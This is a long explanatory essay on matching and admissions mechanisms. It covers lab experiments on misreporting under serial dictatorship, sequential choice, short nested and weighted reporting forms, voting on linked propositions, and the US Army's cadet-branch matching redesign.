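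These applicants didn't have to weigh one attribute against another, because the two places differed only in funding. The 19.5% also leaves out some misreporting, since an applicant who put her second-favourite university first would have gone undetected. But many of these mistakes probably didn't affect the outcome. Applicants whom no programme would admit were twice as likely to make them, and they wouldn't have received funding anyway.

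Hassidim and colleagues reanalysed data from Li's experiment to test whether poor prospects cause misreporting or just go together with lower ability. Each person in the experiment received a random signal of her place in line before submitting a list. Nearly 30% of the lists were false, and people with worse signals misreported more. Because the signals were random, ability can't explain the difference. Hakimov and Khanna's marks were also random, and their data show the same pattern once we allow for lucky choices.

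Evidence from American doctors is less clear-cut. The algorithm that assigns them to hospitals is not strategy-proof, but simulations suggest that an applicant has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being able to gain from a false list. According to Li, 17% of applicants in one survey said their list had not been truthful, and 23% of medical students submitted false lists in a paid experiment with the same algorithm. However, Hassidim and colleagues note that only 5% of the survey's respondents gave strategic reasons. The other 12% said they had made a mistake or mentioned considerations such as family and location, which many economists would count as part of true preferences.

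### Could a false list be the right one?

Serial dictatorship is strategy-proof only for people who care about nothing except which seat they get. Someone who also wants to avoid disappointment may have good reason to submit a false list. So may someone who enjoys getting a high choice, since putting a realistic option first makes that more likely.

In *Rankings-Dependent Preferences*, Kloosterman and Troyan (2024) tested whether people value a good more when they have ranked it higher. They used real goods, including a backpack, a water bottle and a pack of pens. Participants first stated how much each good was worth to them. They then ranked five goods, received one through a mechanism and valued that good again.

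Under serial dictatorship with a random order, people who received the good they had ranked first valued it on average $2.87 more than before, while those who received their fifth choice valued it $0.69 less. Under immediate acceptance, which favours people who rank a good first, the average increase for a first choice was only about $0.60, and the averages did not clearly decline further down the list. Kloosterman and Troyan call their evidence mixed.

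Only about 40% of their participants ranked the goods truthfully under serial dictatorship, fewer than in experiments with assigned values. We would expect this if people care about rank, but it could also reflect the difficulty of pricing a mug or a notebook. A person whose stated values are slightly off will seem to misreport even if her list is sincere.

The evidence on disappointment is also incomplete. According to Kloosterman and Troyan, Dreyfuss and colleagues found that aversion to disappointment could explain some of the errors in Li's data. When Dreyfuss and colleagues later ran their own experiment, people misreported more where the theory predicted they would, but total misreporting was much higher than the theory could explain.

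Hakimov and Khanna's data can't separate these motives from misunderstanding, because each would lead students to misreport when a list determines their seat and stop when it doesn't. The distinction matters in practice because a better explanation of the rule could help someone who misunderstands it but wouldn't change the mind of someone who wants to avoid disappointment.

### What happens when students pick one seat at a time?

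Students in the sequential-choice treatment had no list to manipulate. Their choice accuracy was 84.26% overall, higher than in any other treatment.

| | Lexicographic | Separable | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy, sequential-choice | 91.67% | 85.65% | 75.46% |
| Difference from accuracy-only, in points | −0.3 | +17.9 | +5.1 |
| Difference from full-list | +27.8 | +36.1 | +21.6 |
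| Difference from nested-form | +26.2 | +45.4 | +37.7 |
| Difference from weights-form | +34.1 | +38.9 | +30.2 |

With lexicographic preferences, choosing one option at a time closed nearly all of the gap between the full-list and accuracy-only treatments, but did not improve on the accuracy-only treatment. This is the expected result if the students knew their preferences and had only been misreporting them.

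With separable preferences, students who picked in turn did much better than those in the accuracy-only group, who had no mechanism to worry about. Half of their 36-point gain over full-list was above the accuracy-only level. Removing strategic concerns can at most bring students up to that level, so Hakimov and Khanna conclude that picking in turn must also make the task itself easier. The difference from accuracy-only is significant for separable preferences and overall, but not for lexicographic or complementary preferences on their own.

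The task is easier because an average of only 14 seats are left when the student's turn comes, so she calculates about half as many scores as she would for a full list. She also doesn't have to rank the seats below the best one. With separable preferences, she can discard any seat that is worse than another on every attribute without calculating its score.

### Does the advantage hold for large menus?

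Students choosing sequentially picked less accurately when more seats remained. When 25 to 27 seats were left, they chose their favourite significantly less often than accuracy-only students ranked theirs first. Hakimov and Khanna infer that the advantage of sequential choice comes from giving students fewer seats to choose from.

The time limits may also have played a part. Students had three minutes for each pick, so someone choosing from 27 seats had less than seven seconds per seat, compared with almost 18 for someone ranking all of them. With ten seats left, the time per seat was about equal, and with fewer, the student who was picking had more.

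One possible explanation for the errors with large menus follows from the formulas. If all 27 seats are available, a student with lexicographic or separable preferences can find her favourite without a calculator, because it is always the best field at C without tuition. With complementary preferences, she does better with full tuition in almost half of all rounds, but she may miss this if she scores only a few seats. If this explanation is right, the disadvantage with large menus should come almost entirely from the complementary rounds. Published averages by both menu size and domain would show whether it does.

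Part of the rise in accuracy as the menu shrinks would occur even if students chose at random. A random pick from one, two or three seats is right 61% of the time on average.

### Why does picking in turn help?

Li's explanation is that picking in turn is obviously strategy-proof, so a student needn't think about what others might do.

Zhang points out that picking in turn differs in another way, because it makes a person compare options directly, while a form with many lines may never prompt her to consider what would happen if she swapped two of them. Li's comparison between lists and turns changes both things at once.

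An auction experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, which Zhang reviews, helps to separate them. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best bid is exactly what the object is worth to you. People make fewer mistakes in an equivalent auction where the price rises on a clock and they decide when to drop out. The experiment also included a version in which people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock rise until their bid decided the outcome. This version isn't obviously strategy-proof, but it removed about half of the difference in errors between the first two formats.

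Letting people decide while the clock was running, which does make the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12%, and that effect was not significant. Seeing rivals drop out accounted for almost 40%, although this information did not change the best bid. Zhang thinks the clock draws attention to the comparison between neighbouring bids, but accepts that people may simply have learned from seeing what happened to their bids.

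Results for serial dictatorship are more favourable to Li. Bó and Hakimov tested a procedure in which everyone picks an object at the start and picks again if somebody with higher priority takes it. People chose from menus, as in sequential choice, but their picks were not final. Only 75% always picked truthfully, which was not significantly more than the 72% who submitted truthful lists. When people picked in turn and kept what they chose, 98% were truthful.

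The order of the rounds probably inflates that last figure. Participants always played serial dictatorship last, after 14 rounds of top trading cycles, a rule in which people effectively swap the objects for which they have priority. In those rounds, the group that picked in turn had played an obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles. Still, the gap between 75% and 98% is large.

Those earlier rounds also suggest that obvious strategy-proofness isn't always enough. When a person could take her favourite object immediately, 93% acted truthfully. When she had to turn down the objects on offer and wait for something better, only 56% did, the same share as when people submitted lists, although waiting was also obviously the best strategy in Li's sense. Zhang cites similar evidence from a 2026 rationing experiment by Brown, Stephenson and Velez. Under their obviously strategy-proof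 procedure, people repeatedly chose whether to stop or continue, and this produced the intended outcome no more often than asking everyone once. The researchers blame mistakes that built up over the many steps.

A mechanism's incentive properties don't help a student work out which seat is best for her. Zhang's example is Sudoku, which counts as obviously strategy-proof because the player has no opponent, but is still hard to solve. Hakimov and Khanna's students didn't need to outguess anyone when they picked in turn, yet they missed their best seat in 8% of choices under lexicographic preferences, 14% under separable preferences and 25% under complementary preferences.

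### What does picking in turn cost?

The main drawback of choosing one option at a time is the time it takes. Even in the laboratory, Hakimov and Khanna had to run 12 admission processes side by side. In each of 27 turns, 12 students each picked a seat in a different process while the other 15 waited. All 27 turns together took at most 81 minutes. Running the processes one after another could have taken more than 16 hours.

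The problem would be much worse in a national system. If 100,000 applicants picked one after another and each took three minutes, the process would last almost seven months, running day and night. Officials would also have to reach each applicant at the right moment and decide what to do about those who didn't respond.

Picking in turn may help only a little if ranking is easy. In Bó and Hakimov's experiment, it raised the share of truthful participants from 72% to 98%, but on average they received an object only 0.12 places higher in their own rankings, a gain worth about 36 cents. Many of the false lists had led to the same object as a true list, whereas every wrong pick left the person worse off. The case for picking in turn is stronger when there are many options and people have to work out how they compare.

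Admissions offices can save time by letting many applicants choose at once. In France, students receive offers over several weeks and must respond within five days early in the process and within one day near the end. Hakimov and Khanna also mention staged systems in Inner Mongolia and Tunisia, and expect such systems to bring some of the benefits of small menus.

When students choose in stages, however, an early choice is usually provisional, and they may have to choose again. In Bó and Hakimov's experiment, provisional choices raised truthful behaviour by only three percentage points under serial dictatorship. Under top trading cycles, they raised it from 35% to 55% in the rounds with unrestricted priorities. No obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles exists for those rounds, so provisional choices may be the best available alternative to a list.

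## What is a truthful report when the form cannot express the preference?

A student who ranks all 27 seats, or who picks from the seats still left, always has a true answer, even if she has trouble working it out. With the nine-entry form, there may be no possible list that matches her ranking, and in that case telling her to be truthful doesn't tell her what to write.

### A form that puts the university first

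Suppose Bea's next formula gives the three attributes equal weight, so a seat's score is U + F − T. She fills in the nine-entry form, so the computer sorts the seats by university first. She is second to last in line, so two seats will be left when her turn comes. Here are two pairs of tuition-free seats that might be left.

| Seats left | Scores | Her best seat | What she needs on the form |
|---|---|---|---|
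| A with the best field, C with the middle field | 1,200 and 1,100 | A | A above C |
| A and C, both with the best field | 1,200 and 1,300 | C | C above A |

She has to fill in the form before she knows which pair it will be. If she puts A above C, she gets the wrong seat from the second pair, and if she puts C above A, she gets the wrong seat from the first. With a full list she could write C with the best field, then A with the best field, then C with the middle field, and get the right seat from either pair.

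With this form, Bea has no dominant strategy under serial dictatorship, meaning a report that does at least as well as any other whatever the other students do. Her best report depends on which seats she expects them to take. The three seats are first, second and third in her true ranking, so either mistake moves her down one place, which costs her five yuan. She should put A above C if she thinks the first pair is more likely than the second. A strategy-proof mechanism is supposed to make such guesses unnecessary.

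We could still define the truthful report as the literal answer to each question. Bea prefers C to A when everything else is equal, so she would put C first. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, since of the 81 possible pairs of a seat at C and a seat at A, she prefers C in 49 and A in 31, with one tie. But a student who follows the rule sometimes gives up a better seat, so a student who departs from it may still understand the mechanism well. If Bea's ranking of the universities depended on the tuition, the literal question would have no answer either.

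Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez (2021), in *Mechanism Design meets Priority Design*, make the point more formally about a restricted form that the US Army used. Strategy-proofness compares reporting your true ranking with reporting any other ranking, so it isn't defined for a form that doesn't ask for that ranking.

Letting Bea add weights doesn't solve her problem. In Hakimov and Khanna's weights-form treatment, the computer multiplies each level's rank by its attribute's weight, adds the results, and puts the seat with the lowest total first. Moving from C to A therefore changes the total by the same amount as moving from A to B, although the prestige gaps are 100 and 300 points. Bea prefers A with the best field to C with the middle one, so field needs the larger weight, but she also prefers A with the middle field (1,000) to B with the best one (900), which requires a larger weight on university.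 Hakimov and Khanna first expected this form to cover all separable preferences, and they now note that the uneven gaps prevent it.

### When are separate answers enough?

Bea's difficulty comes from which seats might be left. If every remaining university were always available in every remaining field and at every remaining tuition level, she could answer each question literally and get her favourite, because the best remaining university, field and tuition level would be on offer together. The form doesn't work for her because C may still have a place in the middle field when its best field is gone, so she has to give up some of one attribute to get more of another.

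When a town votes on a road and a library, it can have either, both or neither, so the outcomes form a grid. If a majority decides each project separately, a voter's ballot on the road can only help the side she votes for. If her preferences are also weakly separable, she favours the same side on the road whatever happens to the library, so an honest vote is a dominant strategy and she doesn't have to decide which project matters more to her.

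Salvador Barberà, Hugo Sonnenschein and Lin Zhou proved a kind of converse in 1991. If voters can have any separable preferences over a set of yes/no issues, and every combination of results is possible, then the only strategy-proof rules are those that decide each issue using only the votes on that issue. Michel Le Breton and Arunava Sen showed in 1999 that much the same holds for issues with more than two options, provided the domain of separable preferences is rich enough.

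*Sequential Mechanisms for Multi-type Resource Allocation* studies settings where each person receives one item of each type, such as one car and one house. A separate office allocates each type, and the offices act one after another. Even if every office uses a strategy-proof rule, the whole procedure may not be strategy-proof.

It is strategy-proof if preferences are lexicographic and nobody's ranking of one type depends on what she gets of another. People may then disagree about which type matters most. If the ranking of houses may depend on the car, the result needs two further conditions:

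- **Everyone agrees on the order of importance, and the offices follow it.** Otherwise, a person might have to choose a car before she knows whether she will live in the city, although she cares more about the house and wants a small car only if she lives there.
- **Each office's rule is "non-bossy".** This means that nobody can change what others receive without changing what she receives herself. Without this condition, a person could misreport her ranking of cars, keep the same car, and shift the other cars around so that her rivals no longer want the house she likes.

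Serial dictatorship is non-bossy, because if you take the same car, the people after you choose from the same cars as before.

### Voting on linked issues

Ballots with several questions cause trouble when voters see the questions as connected. In *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker describe a voter who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons to go with them. She thinks the jails are already overcrowded, so her worst outcome is longer sentences without new prisons. Her full order, from best to worst, is both, neither, new prisons only, longer sentences only.

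She should vote for longer sentences if the new prisons are going to pass, and against longer sentences if they aren't. Her vote on the prisons depends in the same way on whether the longer sentences pass. She has to cast both votes at once, so she may regret one of them when she sees the results.

Two yes-or-no issues give four outcomes, which can be ranked in 24 orders. Only the eight weakly separable orders are free of this problem, and with three issues the share is below 1%. These shares would describe real voters only if every order were equally common, and Brams and colleagues don't believe that they are.

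Separate votes can even produce the outcome that everybody likes least. Imagine three voters in a town that can afford two of three projects, where building all three would ruin it. Each voter has a different favourite pair:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | yes | yes | no |
| Second voter | yes | no | yes |
| Third voter | no | yes | yes |
| Result | passes | passes | passes |

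Every project passes by two votes to one, and the town is ruined. If the first voter had known that the third project would pass, she would have voted against one of the other two, and that project would have failed. The political scientists Dean Lacy and Emerson Niou have used a similar example to criticise referendums.

If the projects didn't interact, the same ballots would give each voter her way on two of the three questions, which might be a decent compromise. You can't tell from the ballots whether the projects interact.

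This makes real cases hard to judge. Brams and colleagues examined almost 1.7 million Los Angeles County ballots from November 1990, when Californians voted on three environmental measures. Among these voters, a $742 million bond for buying redwood forests passed by 48.7% to 43.9%, a $437 million bond for parks passed by 45.7% to 42.1%, and a $340 million bond for water projects failed by 42.2% to 43.8%.

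Only 5.9% of voters had chosen that combination on their own ballots. A quarter had voted yes on all three and another quarter no on all three, and two mixed combinations also had more votes than the one that won. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) shows that the winning combination can receive the fewest votes of all eight.

Brams and colleagues call the Los Angeles result a dubious compromise. They suspect that many moderate voters had linked preferences, for instance wanting two of the bonds but not the cost of all three. That is plausible, but a ballot records only the combination a voter chose, not how she ranked the other seven. If most voters saw the measures as unrelated, then on each measure more voters got what they wanted than didn't, even though the result was unpopular as a package.

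One remedy is to vote on the issues in sequence and announce each result before the next vote. According to *Sequential voting rules and multiple elections paradoxes*, this avoids the paradoxes if there is an order of the issues, the same for all voters, in which nobody's preference on an issue depends on later ones once the earlier ones are settled. The paper treats this as a far more reasonable assumption than separability.

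A voter who always wants a road, and wants a higher tax only if the road is built, meets the condition if the vote on the road comes first. The voter with views on prisons doesn't meet it in either order, because her preference on each issue depends on the outcome of the other. If the votes were held in sequence, she would know the first result before casting her second vote, but she would still have to guess the second result when casting her first.

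For two or three related measures, Brams and colleagues would rather let people vote directly on the four or eight combinations, either ranking them or approving as many as they like. They estimate that grouping the 28 statewide propositions on the 1990 ballot in this way would have given each voter about 60 to 90 options.

### Survey answers

Pollsters ask about one issue at a time, so respondents have to assume something about the others. Suppose the voter with views on prisons lives in a state that has neither longer sentences nor new prisons. She would most like to have both, but she prefers neither to only one. If she assumes that nothing else will change, she says no to longer sentences and no to new prisons, and the pollster records her as an opponent of both.

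Her answers can also depend on the order of the questions. If an earlier question gets her thinking about a big prison-building programme, she may answer the next one as if the prisons would be built, and say yes to longer sentences. In 2001, Lacy proposed linked preferences like hers as an explanation for question-order effects. On Lacy's account, a person can have a complete and stable ranking of the combinations and still give different answers, because the question leaves out something that her answer depends on. Such shifts therefore don't have to mean that people lack real opinions, as pollsters often assume.

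### One ranking per market

Families often look for a house and a school at the same time, but the school office asks only for a ranking of schools. Hanaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Partial equilibrium mechanism and inter-sectoral coordination*, studied a version of this problem in the laboratory. Participants submitted a separate ranking for each of two markets (sectors), and their pay depended on the combination they received. Each sector used top trading cycles, which is strategy-proof when there is only one sector.

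Hanaki and colleagues use a two-person example to explain how the dominant strategy disappears. Two people, here called Ann and Bill, each own a house and a school place. Each would prefer the other's house and school place to their own, but a house from one and a school place from the other are worthless together. Ann should therefore rank Bill's house first only if she expects to get his school place as well, and the same is true for Bill. If both try to swap both items, each gets the pair they prefer. If only one swap goes through, both end up with a worthless pair. Either of them can avoid that risk by ranking their own house and school place first, but then nobody trades.

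The experiment had five games, played in groups of three. Two games had a single sector and served as a benchmark. In another two, the sectors were complementary, as houses and schools are. The last game had two sectors that didn't affect each other, so reporting a true ranking in each was still the best strategy.

Participants did well in the simpler of the two complementary games, where the ideal trades followed the same pattern in both sectors. They were about as efficient as in the single-sector games, although they had no dominant strategy. Efficiency fell in the other complementary game, where the ideal trades ran in opposite directions. It also fell in the game with unrelated sectors, which surprised Hanaki and colleagues.

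Losing a dominant strategy therefore did little harm when it was obvious what everyone should do, and people also made mistakes in a game where they still had a dominant strategy. A university applicant is worse off than participants in the simple game, because she faces thousands of strangers with different tastes and there is no obvious plan for all of them to follow.

Running the sectors one after the other substantially reduced the failures. Once the first allocation is final, a participant knows what she has and can rank the items in the second sector accordingly.

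### Colleges and majors in China

In January 2025, 23 Chinese provinces, including Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Sichuan, nested majors under colleges. Hakimov and Khanna modelled their nine-entry form on this system, but the real form is more flexible because applicants can rank majors differently at each college.

Leaving tuition aside, three universities and three fields give nine combinations, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways. A form with a single ranking of fields can express 6 × 6 = 36 of these orders. The Chinese format can express 6 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 1,296, which are exactly the conditionally lexicographic orders in which the university comes first.

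That doesn't help Bea, who still can't put A's best field between C's best and middle fields. The same goes for anyone who would rather study medicine at a good university than forestry at a famous one.

Bea may have a partial solution if she can leave majors off the form. Under serial dictatorship, she could list only the best field at C, followed by the best and middle fields at A. Her two favourite places would then be in the right order, but she would have dropped her third choice, the middle field at C. If the best field has gone at both universities, she gets the middle field at A even when the one at C is free. Whether the omission is worth it depends again on what she expects other people to take.

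### Branches and years of service in the US Army

*Redesigning the US Army's Branching Process* (Greenberg, Pathak and Sönmez, 2024) describes how the US Military Academy at West Point moved from having cadets choose branches in turn to having them submit ranked lists, then to a restricted form, and finally to a fuller one. Until the late 1970s, cadets met in an auditorium, and officers called their names in order of merit. Each cadet picked a branch, such as aviation or engineering, that still had room. From the 1980s, cadets submitted ranked lists of branches instead, and the Army ran a serial dictatorship. Both procedures work well if cadets care only about their branch.

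In 2006 the Army was losing too many junior officers, so it added a second attribute, length of service. According to Sönmez's *Cadet-Branch Matching*, cadets who committed to three additional years received priority for the last 25% of places in each branch. Cadets still ranked only the branches, and separately marked those where they would accept the longer term.

A cadet's first choice might be aviation for five years, her second engineering for five years, and her third aviation for eight. If she marks aviation, she may get it for eight years when she could have had engineering for five. If she doesn't mark it and engineering is full, she may miss aviation too and end up in a branch she likes less than either. Her best answer therefore depends on how popular engineering is.

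The mark could also hurt cadets who were willing to serve longer. Suppose aviation has eight places, two of them reserved for volunteers, and exactly eight cadets apply. The six with the highest merit get the ordinary places. The seventh has volunteered and the eighth hasn't, but both get in because nobody else wants the places. The seventh cadet owes three extra years, while the eighth owes none. If the seventh hadn't volunteered, she would have received the same place on the usual terms.

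In *Matching With (Branch‐of‐Choice) Contracts at the United States Military Academy*, Sönmez and Switzer (2013) proposed that cadets rank combinations of branch and term in a single list. Their mechanism is fair and strategy-proof, while the Academy's was neither. But the Army kept its shorter form for years, partly because it found that form easier for cadets.

Detectable failures were rare. In the classes of 2014 to 2019, an average of 22 cadets a year owed extra years that they could have avoided by not volunteering, and an average of 20 detectably lost out to someone with lower priority. The Army could correct such cases by manually cancelling the extra years. It had no way to find a cadet who was serving eight years in aviation but would have preferred the five years in engineering that went to someone with lower priority, because the form gave her no way to compare the two.

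According to Greenberg and colleagues, Sönmez and Switzer had also found that the old mechanism could produce the same outcome as their own if cadets cared about the branch first and the length of service second. This holds in a Nash equilibrium, where each cadet responds best to the others' choices, so cadets would still have to anticipate one another. The finding helped persuade the Army that the simpler form was good enough.

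Starting with the class of 2020, the Army wanted branches to have more say, so each branch sorted the cadets into three tiers, which now affected priority. In the new mechanism, volunteering moved a cadet ahead of others in her tier for all the places in a branch, not just the reserved quarter. The Army then imposed the longer term on the volunteers with the lowest priority, up to a quarter of the branch. If a branch took 100 cadets and 50 of them had volunteered, the 25 volunteers with the lowest priority served longer, and the other 25 gained priority without serving longer.

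This gave cadets a reason to bluff. A cadet who expected enough lower-ranked cadets to volunteer could offer three more years in the hope of never having to serve them. If she guessed wrong, she owed the years even if she hadn't needed the extra priority, which happened nearly four times as often as under the 2006 mechanism. Surveys of cadets suggested that the system was undermining their trust, and the Army went back to the idea it had rejected.

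Since the class of 2021, cadets have ranked combinations of branch and term. Under the new mechanism, each cadet first applies for her top combination. Every branch keeps the best set of applications received so far that fits its limits on places and longer terms. A cadet without a place then applies for the next combination on her list. Greenberg and colleagues prove that only this mechanism meets all of the Army's aims as they formalise them, including strategy-proofness and respect for the order of merit. The Reserve Officer Training Corps, which trains officers at civilian universities, has also adopted it.

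A cadet who prefers five years in engineering to eight in aviation can now say so, and she no longer needs to guess how many others want to be engineers. According to the 2021 paper, not all cadets used the longer list, but many valued having the option.

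## Do simpler reporting forms help when they fit the preferences?

A short form can't express every ranking, but a student whose preferences fit the form can still report them in full. If people make mistakes because 27 lines are hard to fill in, such a student should make fewer with nine entries. Hakimov and Khanna tested this with two short forms.

### From nine entries to 27 lines

On both forms, a student ranks the three universities, the three fields and the three tuition levels. The computer turns these ranks into points and puts the seat with the fewest points first. On the nested form,

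points = 100 × university rank + 10 × field rank + tuition rank.

On the weights form, the student also chooses three weights between 0 and 100, and

points = university weight × university rank + field weight × field rank + tuition weight × tuition rank.

The nested form is therefore the weights form with the weights fixed at 100, 10 and 1.

Suppose Bea ranks the universities C, A, B; the fields Law, Economics, Finance; and the tuition levels none, half, full. Here are her three seats again, with weights of 20, 30 and 40 on the weights form.

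| Seat | Nested form | Weights form |
|---|---|---|
| Law at C, full tuition | 100 + 10 + 3 = 113 | 20 + 30 + 120 = 170 |
| Finance at C, no tuition | 100 + 30 + 1 = 131 | 20 + 90 + 40 = 150 |
| Economics at A, no tuition | 200 + 20 + 1 = 221 | 40 + 60 + 40 = 140 |

The nested form gives the order she would have under the lexicographic formula 100U + 10F − T. The weights form gives the opposite order, which follows from her separable formula, 30U + 40F − 35T.

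She wouldn't have found those weights by copying them from her formula. With weights of 30, 40 and 35, Law at C and Economics at A tie at 175 points, although her formula puts them 6,500 apart. The computer's scores reflect that C is one rank better than A, but not how much better.

### The short forms against the full list

| | Lexicographic | Separable | Complementary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice accuracy, full-list | 63.89% | 49.54% | 53.86% |
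| Choice accuracy, nested-form | 65.43% | 40.28% | 37.81% |
| Choice accuracy, weights-form | 57.56% | 46.76% | 45.22% |
| Kendall distance, full-list | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Kendall distance, nested-form | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Kendall distance, weights-form | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

All three forms can express lexicographic preferences. Hakimov and Khanna predicted that the short forms would do at least as well as the full list in that domain. The nested form was 1.5 points more accurate than the full list, but the difference was not significant. The weights form was significantly less accurate than both others.

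The experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Each accuracy figure is based on 648 choices, so the difference between two of them has a margin of error of about five points, or more if students in the same session influenced one another. But accuracy with the nested form was clearly well below the 92% that students achieved with a full list when no seats were at stake.

With separable preferences, the full list was significantly more accurate than the nested form but not than the weights form. With complementary preferences, it was significantly more accurate than both. The weights form was significantly more accurate than the nested form in both domains, probably because it doesn't force students to rank by university first. Under the printed complementary formula, the nine free seats often belong all at the top or all at the bottom of the ranking. A student can place them there by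 giving tuition a large weight on the weights form, but can't on the nested form, which always sorts by university first.

The forms were much more alike in what students earned. Over all three domains, the efficiency loss was 8.79% with the full list, 8.64% with the weights form and 9.13% with the nested form. One reason may be that students using the full list could stop ranking early and end up with no seat and no pay, while the short forms always produce a complete list. Hakimov and Khanna prefer the full list because of its higher choice accuracy and lower Kendall distance, not because students earned more with it.

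### Why weights can't express separable preferences

Bea had this problem when her score was U + F − T, and the point formula gives a short proof of it. She has to rank the universities in the order C, A, B and the fields from most to fewest points, because otherwise the form would put seats that differ in only one attribute in the wrong order. Let u be her weight for the university and f her weight for the field, and compare seats with the same tuition.

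She can put A with the best field above C with the middle field only if 2u + f is less than u + 2f, which means u must be less than f. She can put A with the middle field above B with the best field only if 2u + 2f is less than 3u + f, which means f must be less than u. No pair of weights meets both conditions.

Unequal weights in her formula don't solve this problem. If the formula is aU + bF − cT, the first preference holds whenever b is more than half of a, and the second whenever a is more than two thirds of b. Hakimov and Khanna drew a and b from between 30 and 40, so both preferences always held. No student could express her true ranking on the weights form in any of the separable rounds.

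She could come very close, though. For the formula U + F − T, weights of 40, 42 and 50 put only 14 of the 351 pairs in the wrong order, not counting six pairs of seats with equal scores. The resulting Kendall distance of 0.04 is as good as the average in the accuracy-only treatment with lexicographic preferences. The actual average on the weights form was 0.49.

The nested form distorts separable preferences more. A student with the same formula can rank each attribute's levels by their points without a calculator, and she would then get 79 pairs wrong, a distance of 0.23. But the actual average distance was 0.50, no better than a list in random order.

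The restrictions on what students could express explain only part of the errors, and very few of those on the weights form. Most of the distance came from what students chose to enter. Some of those entries may have been based on sensible guesses about which seats would be left, since a student whose ranking doesn't fit the form has no dominant strategy.

### Why didn't the fitting form help more?

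The nested form is very easy to complete when preferences are lexicographic. The screen shows the points for every level, so a student only has to copy the order C, A, B from the prestige points, do the same for the fields, and put the lowest tuition first. Students still missed their best available seat 35% of the time.

The difficulty of ranking accounts for only about 8 points of the full list's 36-point shortfall, as the accuracy-only treatment showed, so a shorter form can't recover much more than that. The nested form uses the same mechanism as the full list, so a student who thinks she should be cautious about university C has just as much reason to rank it lower.

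This makes the short forms hard to justify in this experiment. They fit lexicographic preferences, but ranking is so easy with those preferences that there is little to gain. They don't fit the preferences that make ranking hard, where students could use the help.

A short form also makes mistakes bigger. Swapping two neighbouring lines on a full list puts one pair in the wrong order. On the nested form, swapping two neighbouring tuition levels puts 9 pairs in the wrong order, swapping two fields 27, and swapping two universities 81. If a student with lexicographic preferences is first in line and has put A above C, she gets her tenth-best seat instead of her best and loses 45 yuan, compared with five if she had swapped the top two lines of a full list.

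The nested form also makes tactical reports easier. A student who expects every seat at C to be gone has to move nine lines on a full list, but only one entry on the nested form. However, on the nested form she can't move one popular seat at C down as a precaution without moving the other eight too.

Testing whether the nested form itself helps would require a treatment in which no seats are at stake and students are paid for accuracy. Hakimov and Khanna didn't run that treatment, so the nested form may have reduced the effort of reporting, and the students' tactics could have cancelled out the benefit, leaving only a small difference between nested-form and full-list.

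### Can people choose the right weights?

With lexicographic preferences, the weights form requires all the information the nested form does, plus three weights. Accuracy was almost eight points lower with the weights form, so the added weights seem to have reduced it.

The weights have to be very unequal to produce a lexicographic list. One step down in university must take off more points than two steps down in both field and tuition, so the university weight must be more than twice the other two combined. The field weight must also be more than twice the tuition weight. Weights of about 100, 10 and 1, copied from the formula, would work. A student who thinks these look too extreme and enters 40, 35 and 25 gets 45 pairs wrong, a distance of 0.13, even though she has ranked every attribute's levels correctly. Weights that are too even could explain why the average distance was 0.09 higher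 on the weights form than on the nested form.

Research in decision analysis, which helps people choose between options with several attributes, suggests that this kind of mistake is common. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* describes equalizing bias, the tendency to give different attributes the same weight, as one of the main biases in this area. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, review an earlier experiment by Rezaei in which the true weights were known. With two standard methods, people gave too much weight to the less important attributes and too little to the more important ones.

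A second problem is that the right weight depends on how much the options differ. Going from full tuition to none always improves the rank by two, whether it saves 500 points or 50. If the tuition points were 0, 25 and 50 instead of 0, 250 and 500, Bea would have to cut her tuition weight to a tenth of its size, even though she still cares as much about each point.

People tend not to make this adjustment. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) gives the example of a car buyer who puts a weight of 0.7 on price and 0.1 each on fuel economy, performance and style. The three cars on her list cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. If the best car on each attribute scores 10 and the worst scores 0, the cheapest car wins with 7.0 points, and the most expensive gets 3.0. But the most expensive car is better than the other two on everything except price, and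 it costs only $200 more than the cheapest. The weights form would lead to the same error, because it would count that $200 as two full ranks.

Monat also collects results on a range sensitivity index, which is 1 if people fully adjust their weights when an attribute's range changes and 0 if they don't adjust them at all. The average was 0.34 in each of two studies. One of these, von Nitzsch and Weber's *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), found that people adjusted too little with both of the methods it tested.

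The wording of the question matters a great deal. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking:

- **Direct importance.** People say how important each attribute is. The index was only 0.12, according to Monat.
- **Swing weights.** People say how much it matters to go from the worst level of an attribute to the best. The index was 0.62.
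- **Trade-offs.** People say how much of one attribute they would give up for another. The index was between 0.63 and 0.78.

The last two questions refer to actual levels, so they remind people of the range. But answering them requires the weighing that a short form is meant to avoid. *Best-worst Tradeoff method* (Liang, Brunelli and Rezaei, 2022) concludes from this literature that methods that ignore the ranges, such as direct rating, should be used with great care.

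Even trade-off questions can distort the answers. Sun and colleagues put such questions to 336 people choosing an apartment. The weights people gave the attributes depended on whether the questions compared the other attributes with the most important one or the least important one. Using both sets of comparisons reduced the bias.

Neglecting the range probably did little harm in Wuhan because the ranges were similar. The points for universities and fields each span 400, and those for tuition span 500. The error would do more harm to a real applicant who said that money matters most to her and then faced programmes that all cost about the same. Monat notes that the error often leaves the decision unchanged and does most harm when the options are very close on an attribute with a large weight.

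### How well does the nested form represent China's?

Hakimov and Khanna conclude that forms like the Chinese one don't improve accuracy even when they match people's preferences. Their nested form is stricter than the Chinese one, though, because Chinese applicants can rank majors differently at each college.

If the laboratory form had followed the Chinese one, students might have ranked the nine combinations of field and tuition separately for each university. For a student with the formula U + F − T, this would correct 21 of the 79 wrong pairs, because she could report when a better field at the same university is worth more tuition. The other 58 pairs involve different universities and would stay wrong. She would also need to make 30 entries instead of nine, so the form would no longer be shorter than the full list.

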